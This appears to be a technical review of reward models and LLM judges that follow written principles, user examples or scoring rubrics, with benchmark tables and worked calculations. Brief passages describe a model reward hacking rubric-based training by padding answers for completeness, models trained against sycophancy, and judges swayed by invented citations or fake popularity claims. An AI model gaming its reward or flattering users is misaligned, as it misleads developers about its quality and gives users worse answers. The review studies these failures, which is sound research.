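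The researchers then swapped the labels on some of the four comparisons but left the text unchanged. They kept only swaps that should reverse the user's preference between the two new answers. For instance, if the original labels show a user who values helpfulness and the swapped labels show one who values honesty, the model should choose the more honest answer after the swap. On average, the models changed only 14.05% of their initially correct verdicts (the flip rate), although every swap should have reversed them.

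The models did make some use of the examples. With the 0.5B model and the simplest dataset, including them raised accuracy on the training data from 48% to 97%, but accuracy on new prompts was only 53%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on shortcuts in the text of the examples. Each set of four examples came from a pool of only 100 comparisons, which may have made this easy, because a particular combination could have helped the model recognize a training item and recall its label.

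In both training and testing, Wang and colleagues gave the model an instruction explaining what the "chosen" and "rejected" labels meant and how to use them. This did not reliably help. The flip rate rose from 6.8% to 9.0% on the dataset with two types of user, but fell from 20.8% to 8.2% on one with four types.

Their alternative is test-time training, which briefly adjusts some of the model's weights to the user's examples before it scores new answers. Inside the model, a list of numbers, k, represents each answer. In the simplified one-layer case that Wang and colleagues analyse, the adjustment changes a new answer's score by

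change = c × sum over examples of (k of the chosen answer − k of the rejected answer) · k of the new answer,

where c is a constant and the dot multiplies matching numbers and adds the results. With a positive c, a new answer gains points if its numbers resemble those of the chosen answers, and loses points if they resemble those of the rejected ones.

Swapping all the labels reverses the sign of the adjustment and keeps its size, but this does not always flip the verdict. Suppose answer A leads B by 0.5 before the adjustment. If the examples add 1.0 to the lead, it becomes 1.5 with the original labels and −0.5 with the swapped ones, so the verdict flips. If they add only 0.3, the lead is 0.8 with the original labels and 0.2 with the swapped ones, so A wins both times.

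Test-time training raised the average flip rate to 77.81%. The design makes a high rate likely, so accuracy on new prompts is better evidence that the method is useful. These are the results for the 0.5B model:

| Simulated users | No user information | Examples in the prompt | Test-time training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two types | 49.9% | 53.3% | 75.4% |
| Four types | 58.4% | 60.5% | 64.0% |
| Mixtures of ten reward models | 48.8% | 51.1% | 61.3% |

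Another method that adjusts weights for each user reached about 70% on the first dataset, which also suggests that small models learn more from examples through their weights than through the prompt. Larger models may not have this difficulty. In Pitis and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 turned 32 choices into a useful written profile, though with different data. Real users would be less consistent than simulated ones, and adjusting the weights to their careless choices could make predictions worse.

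### Which contexts models follow

These contexts differ most clearly in how much the model has to infer. A criterion names the quality to look for in the answers. With a scenario, the model has to infer that quality, and with labelled examples, it has to find what the chosen answers have in common. When the context is a demographic group, it may not include the relevant preference at all. This would explain why the same model can follow one kind of context and barely respond to another, but the studies used different data, so only the comparison of criteria with scenarios tests this explanation directly.

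Models may not follow even a plain instruction if it goes against what they usually prefer. Pitis and colleagues told models to give poor responses higher ratings because the goal was to find examples of bad answers. They used the Chatbot Arena comparisons, on which a model that followed the instruction would reverse its usual verdicts. The table shows how often the models chose the answer that people had preferred.

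| Model | No context | Told to prefer poor answers | If every verdict reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM (13B) | 77.1% | 71.9% | 22.9% |
| Mistral RM (7B) | 77.6% | 64.8% | 22.4% |
| Mistral RM after context training | 77.2% | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct as a judge | 72.7% | 69.8% | 27.3% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct as a judge | 77.8% | 35.2% | 22.2% |

UltraRM hardly changed its choices, although it had followed 88% of the RPR criteria. The large Llama judge came much closer to a full reversal than the small one, so following such an instruction may depend partly on model size. Context training moved Mistral RM about halfway to a full reversal. The RPR examples it was trained on always paired two good answers with different strengths, so it could learn which strength to reward but not to prefer a bad answer.

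## Reward models trained to apply a written principle

An ordinary reward model learns its standard from thousands of choices between answers. A developer who wants a different standard, such as shorter answers for a customer service chatbot, usually has to collect new choices and retrain the model. Adding an instruction to the input may not be enough, since UltraRM still chose good answers when Pitis and colleagues told it to prefer poor ones. Some researchers have therefore trained reward models to score answers by a written principle included in the input, so a developer could change the standard by editing that principle.

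### Earlier systems with written rules

In 2022, DeepMind trained a chatbot called Sparrow to follow a list of short rules, such as not making threatening statements. Raters judged whether a conversation broke a particular rule. DeepMind used their judgments to train a classifier that took the rule and the conversation as input and estimated the probability of a violation. Sparrow's training combined this estimate with the score from an ordinary reward model. People who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded 8% of the time.

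In Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022), a language model uses a list of principles, called a constitution, to criticize and correct its own answers. *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026) explains that the principles can also guide a language model in producing preference data for a reward model. In Anthropic's original method, the principles influenced the reward model's scores only through its training data and were not given to it as input, so changing them meant producing new comparisons and training again.

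OpenAI's rule-based rewards (2024) break a policy into small propositions, such as "the answer contains a brief apology" or "the answer is judgmental towards the user". A language model estimates the probability p that each is true of an answer, and

total reward = ordinary reward + w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …,

where each w is a weight. Suppose the apology has a weight of 1 and being judgmental has a weight of −2. A refusal that lectures the user has an ordinary reward of 2.0, no apology and a 90% probability of being judgmental, so its total is 0.2. A polite refusal with an ordinary reward of 1.5 and probabilities of 95% and 5% gets 2.35, so it now wins. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, point out that this method relied on a small, fixed list of about ten principles. Their own aim was a reward model that could apply any principle a user wrote.

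### One pair of answers under two principles

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had the same aim in *RewardAnything*. They describe the task as learning a scoring function S(P,Q,X), where P is the principle, Q the prompt and X the answer, whereas an ordinary reward model is not given a principle.

Suppose a user asks how to boil an egg. Answer A is "Boil it for nine minutes, then cool it in cold water." Answer B gives times for soft and hard yolks, adjusts them for the size of the egg and explains how to peel it. Three imaginary reward models score both answers from 1 to 5 under two principles:

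| Reward model | "Be brief" (A / B) | "Be complete" (A / B) | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the principle | 5 / 2 | 2 / 5 | A, then B |
| Ignores the principle | 3 / 4 | 3 / 4 | B both times |
| Gives the principle some weight | 3 / 4 | 1 / 5 | B both times |

The last model's scores change with the principle, but its general tendency to favor detail still determines which response scores higher. All three models would get a perfect score on a test that used only the principle "be complete."

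### How RewardAnything learns

Yu and colleagues collected 200 principles about the content, structure, tone, logic and style of answers. They used 150 for training and kept 50 for testing. Each training example consists of a principle, a prompt, several answers and a reference ranking of those answers according to the principle. Four large language models each ranked the answers, and an algorithm merged their rankings into the reference ranking. No person checked the roughly 4,000 examples.

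RewardAnything is a version of Qwen3-8B that reads all the answers together, writes out its reasoning, scores each answer from 1 to 5 and ranks them. An answer's score can therefore depend on the other answers, which the definition S(P,Q,X) does not allow for.

The training method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes 20 evaluations of the same answers, and each evaluation earns

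reward = 0.15 × format + 0.85 × accuracy.

The format part checks, for example, that the scores are complete and match the ranking. The accuracy part measures closeness to the reference, and large mistakes lower the reward more than small ones. If the reference scores are 5, 2 and 1, swapping the first two answers lowers it more than swapping the last two. GRPO then makes evaluations with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

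Yu and colleagues raised the share of test pairs their model ranked correctly from 71.3% before any training to 81.9% using GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. When they instead trained the model to imitate the reference evaluations, the share fell to 62.3%. They suggest that imitation led it to memorize examples.

### Where RABench's correct rankings come from

These accuracies come from RABench, Yu and colleagues' test with the 50 unseen principles. For each combination of principle and prompt, ten language models were told to follow the principle and wrote answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then scored and ranked the answers. An algorithm searched each judge's ranking for the longest series of answers whose order enough judges supported, for instance three of the four. The published procedure puts any other answers at the bottom of the combined ranking,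 so an answer can end up last because the judges disagreed about whether it was first or third.

Two people checked every ranking, and Yu and colleagues kept the 1,002 that both considered valid. The two agreed 89% of the time, but because they accepted most rankings, they would have agreed about 74% of the time by chance (implied by the kappa of 0.57). Accepting a ranking of eight or nine answers is much easier than producing one, and a checker could easily miss two answers in the wrong order. The rankings are therefore still mainly the judgments of language models.

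The table shows the share of pairs that each model put in the right order, along with Kendall's tau.

| Model | Type | Accuracy | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward (8B) | Ordinary reward model | 63.0% | 0.26 |
| GRM-Llama3.2 (3B) | Ordinary reward model | 64.8% | 0.30 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | Ordinary reward model | 71.4% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-8B | LLM judge | 71.3% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LLM judge | 72.8% | 0.60 |
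| DeepSeek-V3 | LLM judge | 80.7% | 0.61 |
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge | 82.5% | 0.65 |
| RewardAnything (8B) | Trained on principles | 81.9% | 0.65 |

RewardAnything is a small model, but it did about as well as GPT-4.1. However, the same four judges produced the rankings for both its training and the test, so its score partly measures how well it learned to imitate them. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini also helped set the correct answers they were tested against.

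Training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 10.6 points, but its judgment probably improved by less than that. If a model ranks every answer without ties, tau is twice the accuracy minus 1. This holds for GPT-4.1 (2 × 0.825 − 1 = 0.65), but the untrained Qwen3-8B's tau of 0.53 corresponds to an accuracy of 76.5%, not 71.3%, probably because incomplete or unreadable evaluations count as errors in the accuracy but not in tau. If so, training improved the model's judgment by about 6 points, and the rest of the gain came from fewer incomplete or unreadable evaluations.

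In a further experiment, Yu and colleagues removed the principles during both training and testing, and the model still ranked 67.4% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. General quality alone is enough to reach this score because the ten models that wrote the answers differed greatly in ability, and a weak model's answer is likely to follow the principle badly and be worse in other ways too. The ordinary reward models scored between 63% and 71%, so they may hardly have used the principle.

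Principles did help with reward models' known bias toward long, well-formatted answers. The hard questions in RM-Bench pair a short, correct answer with a longer, better-formatted but incorrect one. Given a principle that put accuracy above style and length, RewardAnything chose correctly 84.4% of the time, compared with 52.6% for Skywork's reward model. Qwen3-8B, the model RewardAnything is built on, scored 74.4% without the additional training, so much of the advantage comes from starting with a language model that already follows instructions.

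### From written feedback to yes-or-no principles

Wang and colleagues took their principles from people's comments on answers. They started with 40,821 prompts, each with two answers, and up to three people had written a paragraph of feedback on each answer. DeepSeek-V3 listed the principles each paragraph touched on, quoted the relevant words, and recorded whether the answer satisfied each one. A comment that a corrected program works but lacks explanatory notes might produce "accuracy: yes" and "inline comments: no".

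The researchers then discarded most of this material. They removed principles without a matching quotation, principles that were only partly satisfied, and "helpfulness", which is an overall verdict. They also kept a principle only if everyone else who had commented on the same answer raised a similar one. These filters reduced 1.2 million entries to about 100,000, or 33,000 after combining the different people's versions, with 1,414 distinct principles. In a check of 126 examples, at least two of the three volunteers agreed with the extracted principle and verdict 88.9% of the time.

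More than half of the principles are single words, such as "clarity", so what counts as clear depends on the reward model. Similarly, the one-sentence definition in Röttger and colleagues' experiment left people to decide what counted as hateful.

The reward model answers "Yes" or "No" to whether an answer satisfies the principle, and

reward = log P(Yes) − log P(No).

Suppose the model gives the short answer about eggs a 95% probability of satisfying "be brief" and the long one 10%. Their rewards are 2.9 and −2.2. Under "be complete", the probabilities might be 30% and 90%, giving rewards of −0.8 and 2.2, so the long answer now scores higher. A reward of zero always means that the model assigns "Yes" and "No" equal probability, whereas a score from an ordinary reward model has no fixed meaning.

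The formula measures the model's certainty, which can differ from how well the answer satisfies the principle. Two answers may both be plainly brief, but if the model gives one a 99% probability of being brief and the other 99.9%, their rewards differ by 2.3. Wang and colleagues consider this emphasis on answers near the extremes an advantage, because it gives those answers more influence on training. This helps if the model's certainty reflects real differences between answers, but it also gives more influence to any quirk of wording that affects the certainty.

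The reward model has two versions. The one based on Llama 3.3 70B answers directly, in less than a tenth of a second. The one based on Qwen3-32B reasons first and takes more than ten seconds.

### What PrincipleBench measures

Wang and colleagues created PrincipleBench to test whether the models follow principles, using human judgments that an earlier project had collected but not released. Three people had judged answers on seven principles. Wang and colleagues kept a judgment only when all three agreed. They kept a pair of answers only when one satisfied the principle and the other did not. This left 487 items.

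The table compares the fast version with a Bradley-Terry reward model that was trained on the same prompts and answers but was not given the principle. The number of items per principle can be calculated from the published percentages.

| Principle | Items | With the principle | Bradley-Terry, no principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adherence to prompt requirements | 150 | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Accuracy of facts | 94 | 89.4% | 91.5% |
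| Completeness of essential information | 89 | 92.1% | 88.8% |
| Alignment with the prompt | 59 | 94.9% | 89.8% |
| Avoidance of repetition | 39 | 100% | 89.7% |
| Clarity of expression | 32 | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| Use of the right language | 24 | 87.5% | 83.3% |
| All | 487 | 91.6% | 89.5% |

The model that read the principle got only ten more items right than the one that did not. A gap this small could be due to chance or to other differences in how the two models were trained. The human labels are much better than those in RABench, but all seven principles describe qualities that people usually want. An answer that satisfies one is usually the better answer overall, so a reward model can choose it without knowing which principle applies.

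### Correctness and other principles

RM-Bench and JudgeBench mainly test whether a reward model prefers correct answers. A high score on them did not predict a high score on PrincipleBench:

| Model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLBFF, immediate answer (70B) | 83.6% | 76.3% | 91.6% |
| Bradley-Terry, no principle (70B) | 78.5% | 68.9% | 89.5% |
| RLBFF, reasons first (32B) | 86.2% | 81.4% | 83.8% |
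| RewardAnything (8B) | 83.1% | 62.6% | 73.5% |
| RM-R1, reasons first (32B) | 83.9% | 66.0% | 73.9% |

(Yu and colleagues reported 86.4% for RewardAnything on RM-Bench. Wang and colleagues found that this was an average over questions, while the other scores average the four subject areas equally.)

Wang and colleagues suggest that models which reason before answering pay too much attention to correctness, because their earlier training rewarded correct solutions in mathematics and programming. If so, these models should do well when the principle is accuracy of facts, but the RLBFF model that reasons first scored 84.0% on it, below both models that answer immediately. RewardAnything scored 61.7%, its lowest result for any of the seven principles.

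Model size may be a better explanation. All the models that answer immediately have 70 billion parameters and probably know more facts, while those that reason first have between 8 and 49 billion. Scoring also differs, because models that compare answers side by side have to choose correctly in both orders, which lowers the score expected from guessing from 50% to 25%. On JudgeBench, RewardAnything got 77.1% right when the better answer came first and 65.1% when it came second, but only 62.6% in both orders. The RLBFF model that reasons first is exempt from this rule because it scores answers separately.

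The choice of principle also affected the results on correctness. Wang and colleagues picked a principle for each category of test question, and for JudgeBench's reasoning problems they picked "ethical compliance". When every category used "accuracy of information" instead, the 70B model's overall JudgeBench score fell from 76.3% to 70.9%, and its score on the reasoning problems fell from 74.5% to 69.4%. Ethical compliance seems an odd standard for a reasoning problem, so the wording may have helped for reasons unrelated to its meaning, although the difference on those problems is only about five questions.

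### What a decisive test needs

A test of whether a reward model follows its principle should have the model judge the same two answers under opposed principles, as in the egg example. RABench can't do this, because the language models wrote new answers for each principle.

In a test of whether reward models apply a written principle, people should decide which answer satisfies the principle, and the prompt should not reveal it. If a user asks, "Briefly, how do I boil an egg?", a reward model can choose the short answer without reading the principle "be brief". PrincipleBench has a similar problem in 233 of its 487 items, where the principle is to meet the prompt's requirements, stay aligned with the prompt or use the right language, so the prompt largely determines the right choice.

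Pitis and colleagues' preference reversal dataset nearly meets all three conditions, although GPT-4 Turbo wrote its answers and criteria. Neither Yu and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report testing their models on it.

Similar tests exist for judges of images and other media. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) collected human judgments of the same answers under several criteria and measured whether judges detected cases where two criteria favoured different answers. *DyCoRM* (2026), on reward models for generated images, prioritises pairs whose order can change with the criterion.

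*Omni-Reward* (2025) estimated how much a judge's usual preferences interfere with applying a stated criterion. It first had each judge choose without the criterion, then split the items by whether this choice matched the correct answer under the criterion. When the judges received the criterion, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 26.3% lower on the mismatched items than on the matched ones, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 18.5% lower. Some of this gap probably reflects difficulty, because a judge that misreads an image will often choose wrongly both with and without the criterion, and such items fall mostly into the mismatched group.

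Training data can have the same weakness as the tests. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (2026) warns that a pair intended to illustrate a criterion may differ mainly in fluency or formatting, and proposes checking each pair. The check compares the two answers' gap on the criterion with their gap in overall quality, and favours pairs where the criterion accounts for more of the difference. But it also requires the chosen answer to be better overall, which excludes pairs where the answer that better meets the criterion is worse overall. A reward model would need such pairs to learn that a principle can override its usual preference.

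### Effects on the trained assistant

Yu and colleagues also used RewardAnything to train an assistant, with 2,000 prompts and one principle, which was to refuse harmful requests gently, offer alternatives and not refuse safe requests. The assistant refused slightly fewer safe requests than the original Qwen3-8B or a version trained with Skywork's reward model, and more of its refusals offered alternatives. For ordinary questions, GPT-4.1 also preferred the assistant's answers, but GPT-4.1 was one of the judges whose rankings were used to train RewardAnything.

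Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B with the RLBFF reward model that reasons before scoring. Qwen3-32B's score on Arena Hard v2, a test of difficult requests, rose from 44.0% to 55.6%, compared with 47.5% after training with the Bradley-Terry model. Qwen3-32B did not see the principles, and the test measured overall quality. The result shows that rewards based on principles can produce a better general assistant, but not that developers can choose its behaviour by choosing a principle. Besides using principles, the RLBFF model differed from the Bradley-Terry model by writing out its reasoning before scoring.

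A list of principles also leaves open how to combine them. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, found that an LLM judge given a list agreed with a simple majority vote of the same principles only 73% of the time. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, made the combination explicit. They turned the published constitution for Anthropic's Claude into 329 separately scored criteria and used 89 of them in a weighted sum:

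reward = w₁ × score on criterion 1 + … + w₈₉ × score on criterion 89.

For each set of weights, the researchers selected the highest-scoring of several answers to every prompt and trained a language model on those answers. The prompts and available answers stayed the same, so any difference between the trained models comes from the weights or from random variation in training.

When Gaebler and colleagues raised the weight on conservative arguments and lowered the weight on liberal ones by the same amount, all three tested models gave more conservative answers, including on political topics left out of the training. This is better evidence of control than a higher score on a general test, because the researchers chose the direction of the change. However, raising the weight on fulfilling requests made the models more harmful as well as more helpful. The researchers also added a penalty for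 sycophancy, which they measured by removing the user's opinion from the prompt and checking whether the model's answer changed. Models trained with the penalty were much less sensitive to users' opinions.

In all these experiments, changing the principles changes the reward immediately, but the assistant changes only after more training. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) proposes giving the principles to the assistant as well. During training, each prompt comes with a randomly chosen constitution, or set of principles, so the assistant learns to revise its answers according to whichever principles it receives. Developers could then change the principles without retraining the assistant.

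A reward model can make an assistant worse even when it applies its written standard accurately. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trained model that scored better than its starting version when judges used the training criteria, but worse when similar judges compared the answers without them. The criteria rewarded completeness more directly than they penalized wordiness, factual errors and irrelevant material. Using a stronger model to check the criteria reduced the problem but did not remove it. An assistant trained only to "be complete" might explain how to peel an egg to someone who asked only how long to boil it, and a reward model that applied that principle perfectly would reward the extra instructions.

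## LLM judges given a scoring rubric

Instead of training a reward model on principles, a developer can use a general language model as a judge and put a scoring rubric in its prompt. If the judge follows the rubric's descriptions of each level, its verdict should stay the same when someone renumbers the levels or lists other criteria alongside. Several studies from 2026 tested this, and one also examined how the judge behaves without any criteria.

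### Renumbering the levels

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed the numbers on rating scales and kept the descriptions. On the normal scale, 5 means excellent and 1 means very poor. On the reversed scale, 1 means excellent and 5 means very poor. To compare the two, they convert the reversed scores back:

remapped score = 6 − reversed score.

On a scale from 1 to 10, the score is subtracted from 11 instead. Suppose a judge finds the coherence of a summary good, the second-best level, and gives it a 4 on the normal scale. Three imaginary judges show what can happen next:

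| Judge | Normal score | Reversed score | Remapped score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the descriptions | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Drifts towards the usual number | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Ignores the descriptions | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Only the first judge is consistent. The study counts exact matches, so it records both of the other judges' results as mismatches, although one is off by one level and the other by two. A summary that deserves a 3 would not show the third judge's inconsistency, because 3 is the middle of both scales.

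As a noise baseline, Kim and colleagues ran the normal scale a second time and calculated

lost agreement = agreement between two normal runs − agreement between normal and remapped scores.

On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries, Google's Gemma 4 31B gave the same score 97.7% of the time on a repeat run, but only 80.8% of the time after the reversal, a drop of 16.9 percentage points. GPT-5.4 gave the same score 86.2% and 81.9% of the time, a drop of only about 4 points. Without the repeat run, the two judges would have looked about equally reliable.

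Kim and colleagues use 0.02, or 2 points, as the threshold for a loss that matters. This allows for the small differences expected between identical runs, but it is a practical reference point, not a statistical test.

### How much agreement judges lost

The researchers tested seven judges on five benchmarks. Agreement fell in 34 of the 35 combinations and stayed the same in the other. It fell by more than 2 points in 30 of them.

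| Benchmark | Scale | Smallest loss (points) | Largest loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 1–5 | 2.7 (Qwen3.5-27B) | 24.9 (GPT-4o mini) |
| BiGGen-Bench | 1–5 | 0.8 (GPT-5 mini) | 24.2 (GPT-4o mini) |
| MT-Bench | 1–10 | 6.7 (GPT-5 mini) | 33.3 (Gemma 4 31B) |
| JudgeBench | 1–5 | 0.0 (GPT-5.4) | 16.1 (GPT-4o mini) |
| RewardBench | 1–5 | 1.7 (GPT-5.4) | 22.2 (Gemma 4 31B) |

The count of 30 includes some weak results. The four open-weight judges scored the full benchmarks, but the three OpenAI judges apparently scored far fewer answers. Their agreement rates on RewardBench are all multiples of 1/60, so GPT-5.4's loss of 1.7 points there would come from a single answer. A safer count is the 25 combinations in which the loss was above the threshold and its 95% confidence interval excluded zero.

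Judges might also be less consistent on the reversed scale because it is unfamiliar. Kim and colleagues checked this with GPT-4o mini on part of SummEval. The model repeated 90.2% of its scores on the normal scale and 86.6% on the reversed one, but its scores on the two scales matched only 65.0% of the time. The added inconsistency therefore explains only a small part of this judge's loss.

The cause of the error inside the judge is less clear. The number may influence the judge's assessment of the summary, or the judge may assess the summary correctly and then write the number that usually goes with that assessment. The judges had to explain their reasoning before giving a score, so comparing the explanations with the scores could help distinguish these two problems. Asking for "good" or "excellent" instead of a number might fix the second problem but not necessarily the first.

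For six of the seven judges, the loss on SummEval was smallest for consistency (whether the summary is faithful to its source) and largest for coherence or relevance. The researchers hypothesize that judges rely less on the usual numbers when they can check a criterion against a text. But GPT-5.4, the seventh judge, lost most on consistency, and on BiGGen-Bench safety was the second most affected capability even though its criteria were fairly explicit.

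On BiGGen-Bench, reversing the scale changed the highest-ranked system for two of the seven judges. Kim and colleagues propose scoring every answer on both the normal and reversed scales and averaging the results. On the three benchmarks with a known winner, this was more accurate than scoring once on the normal scale in 17 of 21 cases.

Most of that gain may come from averaging two runs, which also breaks ties by allowing half points. A follow-up with the four open-weight judges compared averaging one run in each direction with averaging two runs in the same direction. The mixed average did not clearly beat both same-direction averages in any of 20 cases. For Gemma on RewardBench, it was 2.8 points more accurate than two normal runs but only 0.2 points more accurate than two runs on the unfamiliar reversed scale.

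### Criteria judged together

When a rubric contains several criteria, a judge can assess each one in a separate request, or save time by assessing them all at once. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), a study from Peking University and Tencent, found that the two methods often give different verdicts on the same criterion. The researchers call this rubric interference.

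In one example, a judge scored a plausible but unsourced answer to a fill-in-the-blank question about business ethics. When factuality was the only criterion, the judge gave it 3 out of 5 because the idea was accurate but unsupported. When the criteria also included comprehension and readability, the factuality score was 2, with the explanation that the response had no factual evidence at all. The comprehension score rose from 3 to 4.

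The study used three datasets. HealthBench has medical conversations with a list of criteria that an answer either meets or does not. ResearchQA has scientific questions, with each criterion scored from 0 to 4. FLASK has general requests, always with three criteria scored from 1 to 5. The main measure is

agreement = share of criteria with the same verdict alone and in the full list.

The judges were four open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The largest, Qwen3-32B, gave consistent judgments on 88.7% of criteria in HealthBench, 72.0% in ResearchQA and 70.1% in FLASK. Runs with different random seeds agreed at least 98% of the time, so noise explains little of the inconsistency.

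The researchers also report that Qwen3-32B kept every verdict the same in only 36% of HealthBench conversations. This is lower than the 88.7% for individual verdicts because a long list is likely to include at least one change, even when each verdict is fairly stable. If each of ten verdicts independently has an 88.7% chance of staying the same, all ten will do so 30% of the time (0.887¹⁰). If each verdict changed only 2% of the time, as in repeated runs, all ten would stay the same about 82% of the time.

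Interference grew with the number of criteria. On ResearchQA, the average difference between the scores Qwen3-32B gave when it judged criteria separately and when it judged them together rose from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight. Scores also changed with the order and content of the list. When the researchers shuffled the criteria, Qwen3-14B kept all its scores the same for only 26% of answers. When they added criteria from unrelated conversations, Qwen3-32B kept all its scores the same for only 20%.

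### Training a judge to keep criteria apart

The researchers' remedy is to train the judge on its own separate judgments, without human labels. The judge first writes a joint evaluation, with an analysis and a verdict for each criterion. A slowly updated copy of the judge then reads each analysis next to the one criterion it concerns, and calculates how likely each word would be if the other criteria were absent. Training moves the judge's own word probabilities, which it calculated with the whole list in view, towards those of the copy:

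loss = mismatch in the analyses + 0.4 × mismatch in the verdicts and formatting.

For the second part, the copy also sees the whole list, so this part preserves the format and does not correct the verdicts directly. The verdicts become more consistent because the analyses before them become more consistent. During training, the researchers also shuffle the criteria and sometimes add irrelevant ones.

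The table shows agreement between separate and joint verdicts before and after training.

| Judge | HealthBench | ResearchQA | FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.3% → 83.0% | 71.1% → 85.3% | 60.9% → 72.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.9% → 87.4% | 77.4% → 91.4% | 72.0% → 81.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4% → 90.3% | 76.8% → 90.0% | 72.2% → 80.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.7% → 88.1% | 72.0% → 88.0% | 70.1% → 83.6% |

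Training helped in every case except Qwen3-32B on HealthBench. Training on one dataset also helped on another. Qwen3-14B reached 82.0% on FLASK after training only on ResearchQA, slightly more than after training on FLASK itself.

The method assumes that a judge's separate verdicts are better than its joint ones. This looks doubtful for the two smallest judges, whose HealthBench verdicts the researchers compared with GPT-4.1's. Before training, Qwen3-8B matched GPT-4.1 on 77.3% of criteria when it judged them together, but on only 72.9% when it judged them separately. Training lowered the joint figure to 73.1%, perhaps because the judge learned to repeat the mistakes it makes when judging criteria separately. Llama's joint verdicts also matched GPT-4.1 more often than its separate ones did, but training still raised its joint figure from 72.6% to 75.5%. The researchers acknowledge that a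 related criterion can sometimes provide useful context.

### The halo effect

Human ratings can show a halo effect, in which a rater's impression of one quality, or of the whole, influences their ratings of other qualities. For example, a teacher who admires an essay's sentences may also give it a higher mark for evidence. The psychologist Edward Thorndike documented the effect in 1920.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) cites the halo effect as a reason to have LLM judges assess criteria separately, and cites Feuer and colleagues (2025), among others, for related effects in LLM judges. But not all interference is a halo effect. A halo effect moves the scores for different criteria closer together, while in the business ethics example the scores for comprehension and factuality moved apart.

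Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether LLM judges are more accurate when they receive each rubric criterion in a separate request. Three judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, applied rubrics to nine sets of answers with human labels, once with one criterion per request and once with the whole rubric. The researchers compared each judge on each set with Jev, a decision model that returns a probability for every permitted verdict and writes no text. Jev's verdicts stayed the same, so they served as a fixed baseline.

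| | One criterion at a time | Whole rubric |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge significantly more accurate than Jev | 4 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| LLM judge significantly less accurate than Jev | 4 of 27 | 4 of 27 |
| Cost relative to Jev (Luna / Gemini / DeepSeek) | 29 / 325 / 66 times | 16 / 182 / 54 times |

Having the judges read the whole rubric at once hardly changed how they compared with Jev, and it cut the cost by nearly half for two of them. This is consistent with the results on interference, because accuracy can stay the same while many individual verdicts change. These judges were newer than the Qwen3 and Llama models and may be less prone to interference. The two sets of runs were eight days apart, so an update to one of the models could have hidden or created a small difference.

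A developer who needs only an average score over many answers may therefore lose little by scoring all the criteria in one request. Separate requests make more sense when the score on each criterion matters, for instance when it determines whether a medical answer counts as safe.

### Cues outside the criteria

A judge may also respond to things that its instructions don't mention or tell it to ignore. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) ran twelve tests for this on seven LLM judges. The judges compared two answers without a scoring scale, but their instructions named six criteria, including helpfulness, accuracy and depth. The instructions also told them to ignore the answers' order and length and the assistants' names.

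Each test changes something that should not affect the verdict, such as the order of the answers, or adds a sentence claiming that 90% of people prefer the worse answer. To exclude changes due to chance, the researchers sent each original prompt twice and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on the repeat from the share that changed in the test, as Weng and colleagues did for safety policies.

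This figure can slightly understate the effect of a cue. Suppose a judge changes 10 of 100 verdicts by chance on a repeat, and a cue alone would change 20. Chance reverses 2 of those 20 and changes 8 of the other 80, so 26 verdicts change in total. Subtracting 10 leaves 16 instead of 20. One of the twelve tests replaces the better answer's reasoning with nonsense. The verdict should change in that test, so the researchers count the verdicts that stay the same.

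Averaged over the twelve tests, the median for five LLM judges from 2026 was 9.7 such errors per 100 verdicts, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The table shows some of the individual results.

| Cue | GPT-4o | 2026 judges, median | 2026 judges, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone | 30 | 35 | 29 to 38 |
| Invented citation in the better answer | 14 | 29 | 26 to 35 |
| Padding in the better answer | 4 | 14 | 10 to 19 |
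| Invented citation in the worse answer | 12 | 12 | 9 to 32 |
| Claim that most people prefer the worse answer | 3 | 5 | 1 to 6 |
| Order of the answers swapped | 21 | 3 | 1 to 6 |
| Famous model's name on the worse answer | 6 | 2 | 1 to 6 |

These results do not show that judges have become more biased overall, because the comparison reverses when only the older tests are counted. Nine of the twelve tests come from an earlier benchmark called CALM, and Lukassen and colleagues added the other three, including citations and padding in the better answer. On the CALM tests alone, the average is about 9.2 for GPT-4o and 7.4 for the median 2026 judge.

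The 2026 judges mostly followed the instructions to ignore order and names. Decision models given the same instructions did worse. Swapping the answers changed 8 to 24 more verdicts per 100 than expected by chance. The result for length is less clear. The 2026 judges rated padded answers less favorably, but the padding repeated what the answer had already said, so the cause may have been the repetition rather than the length.

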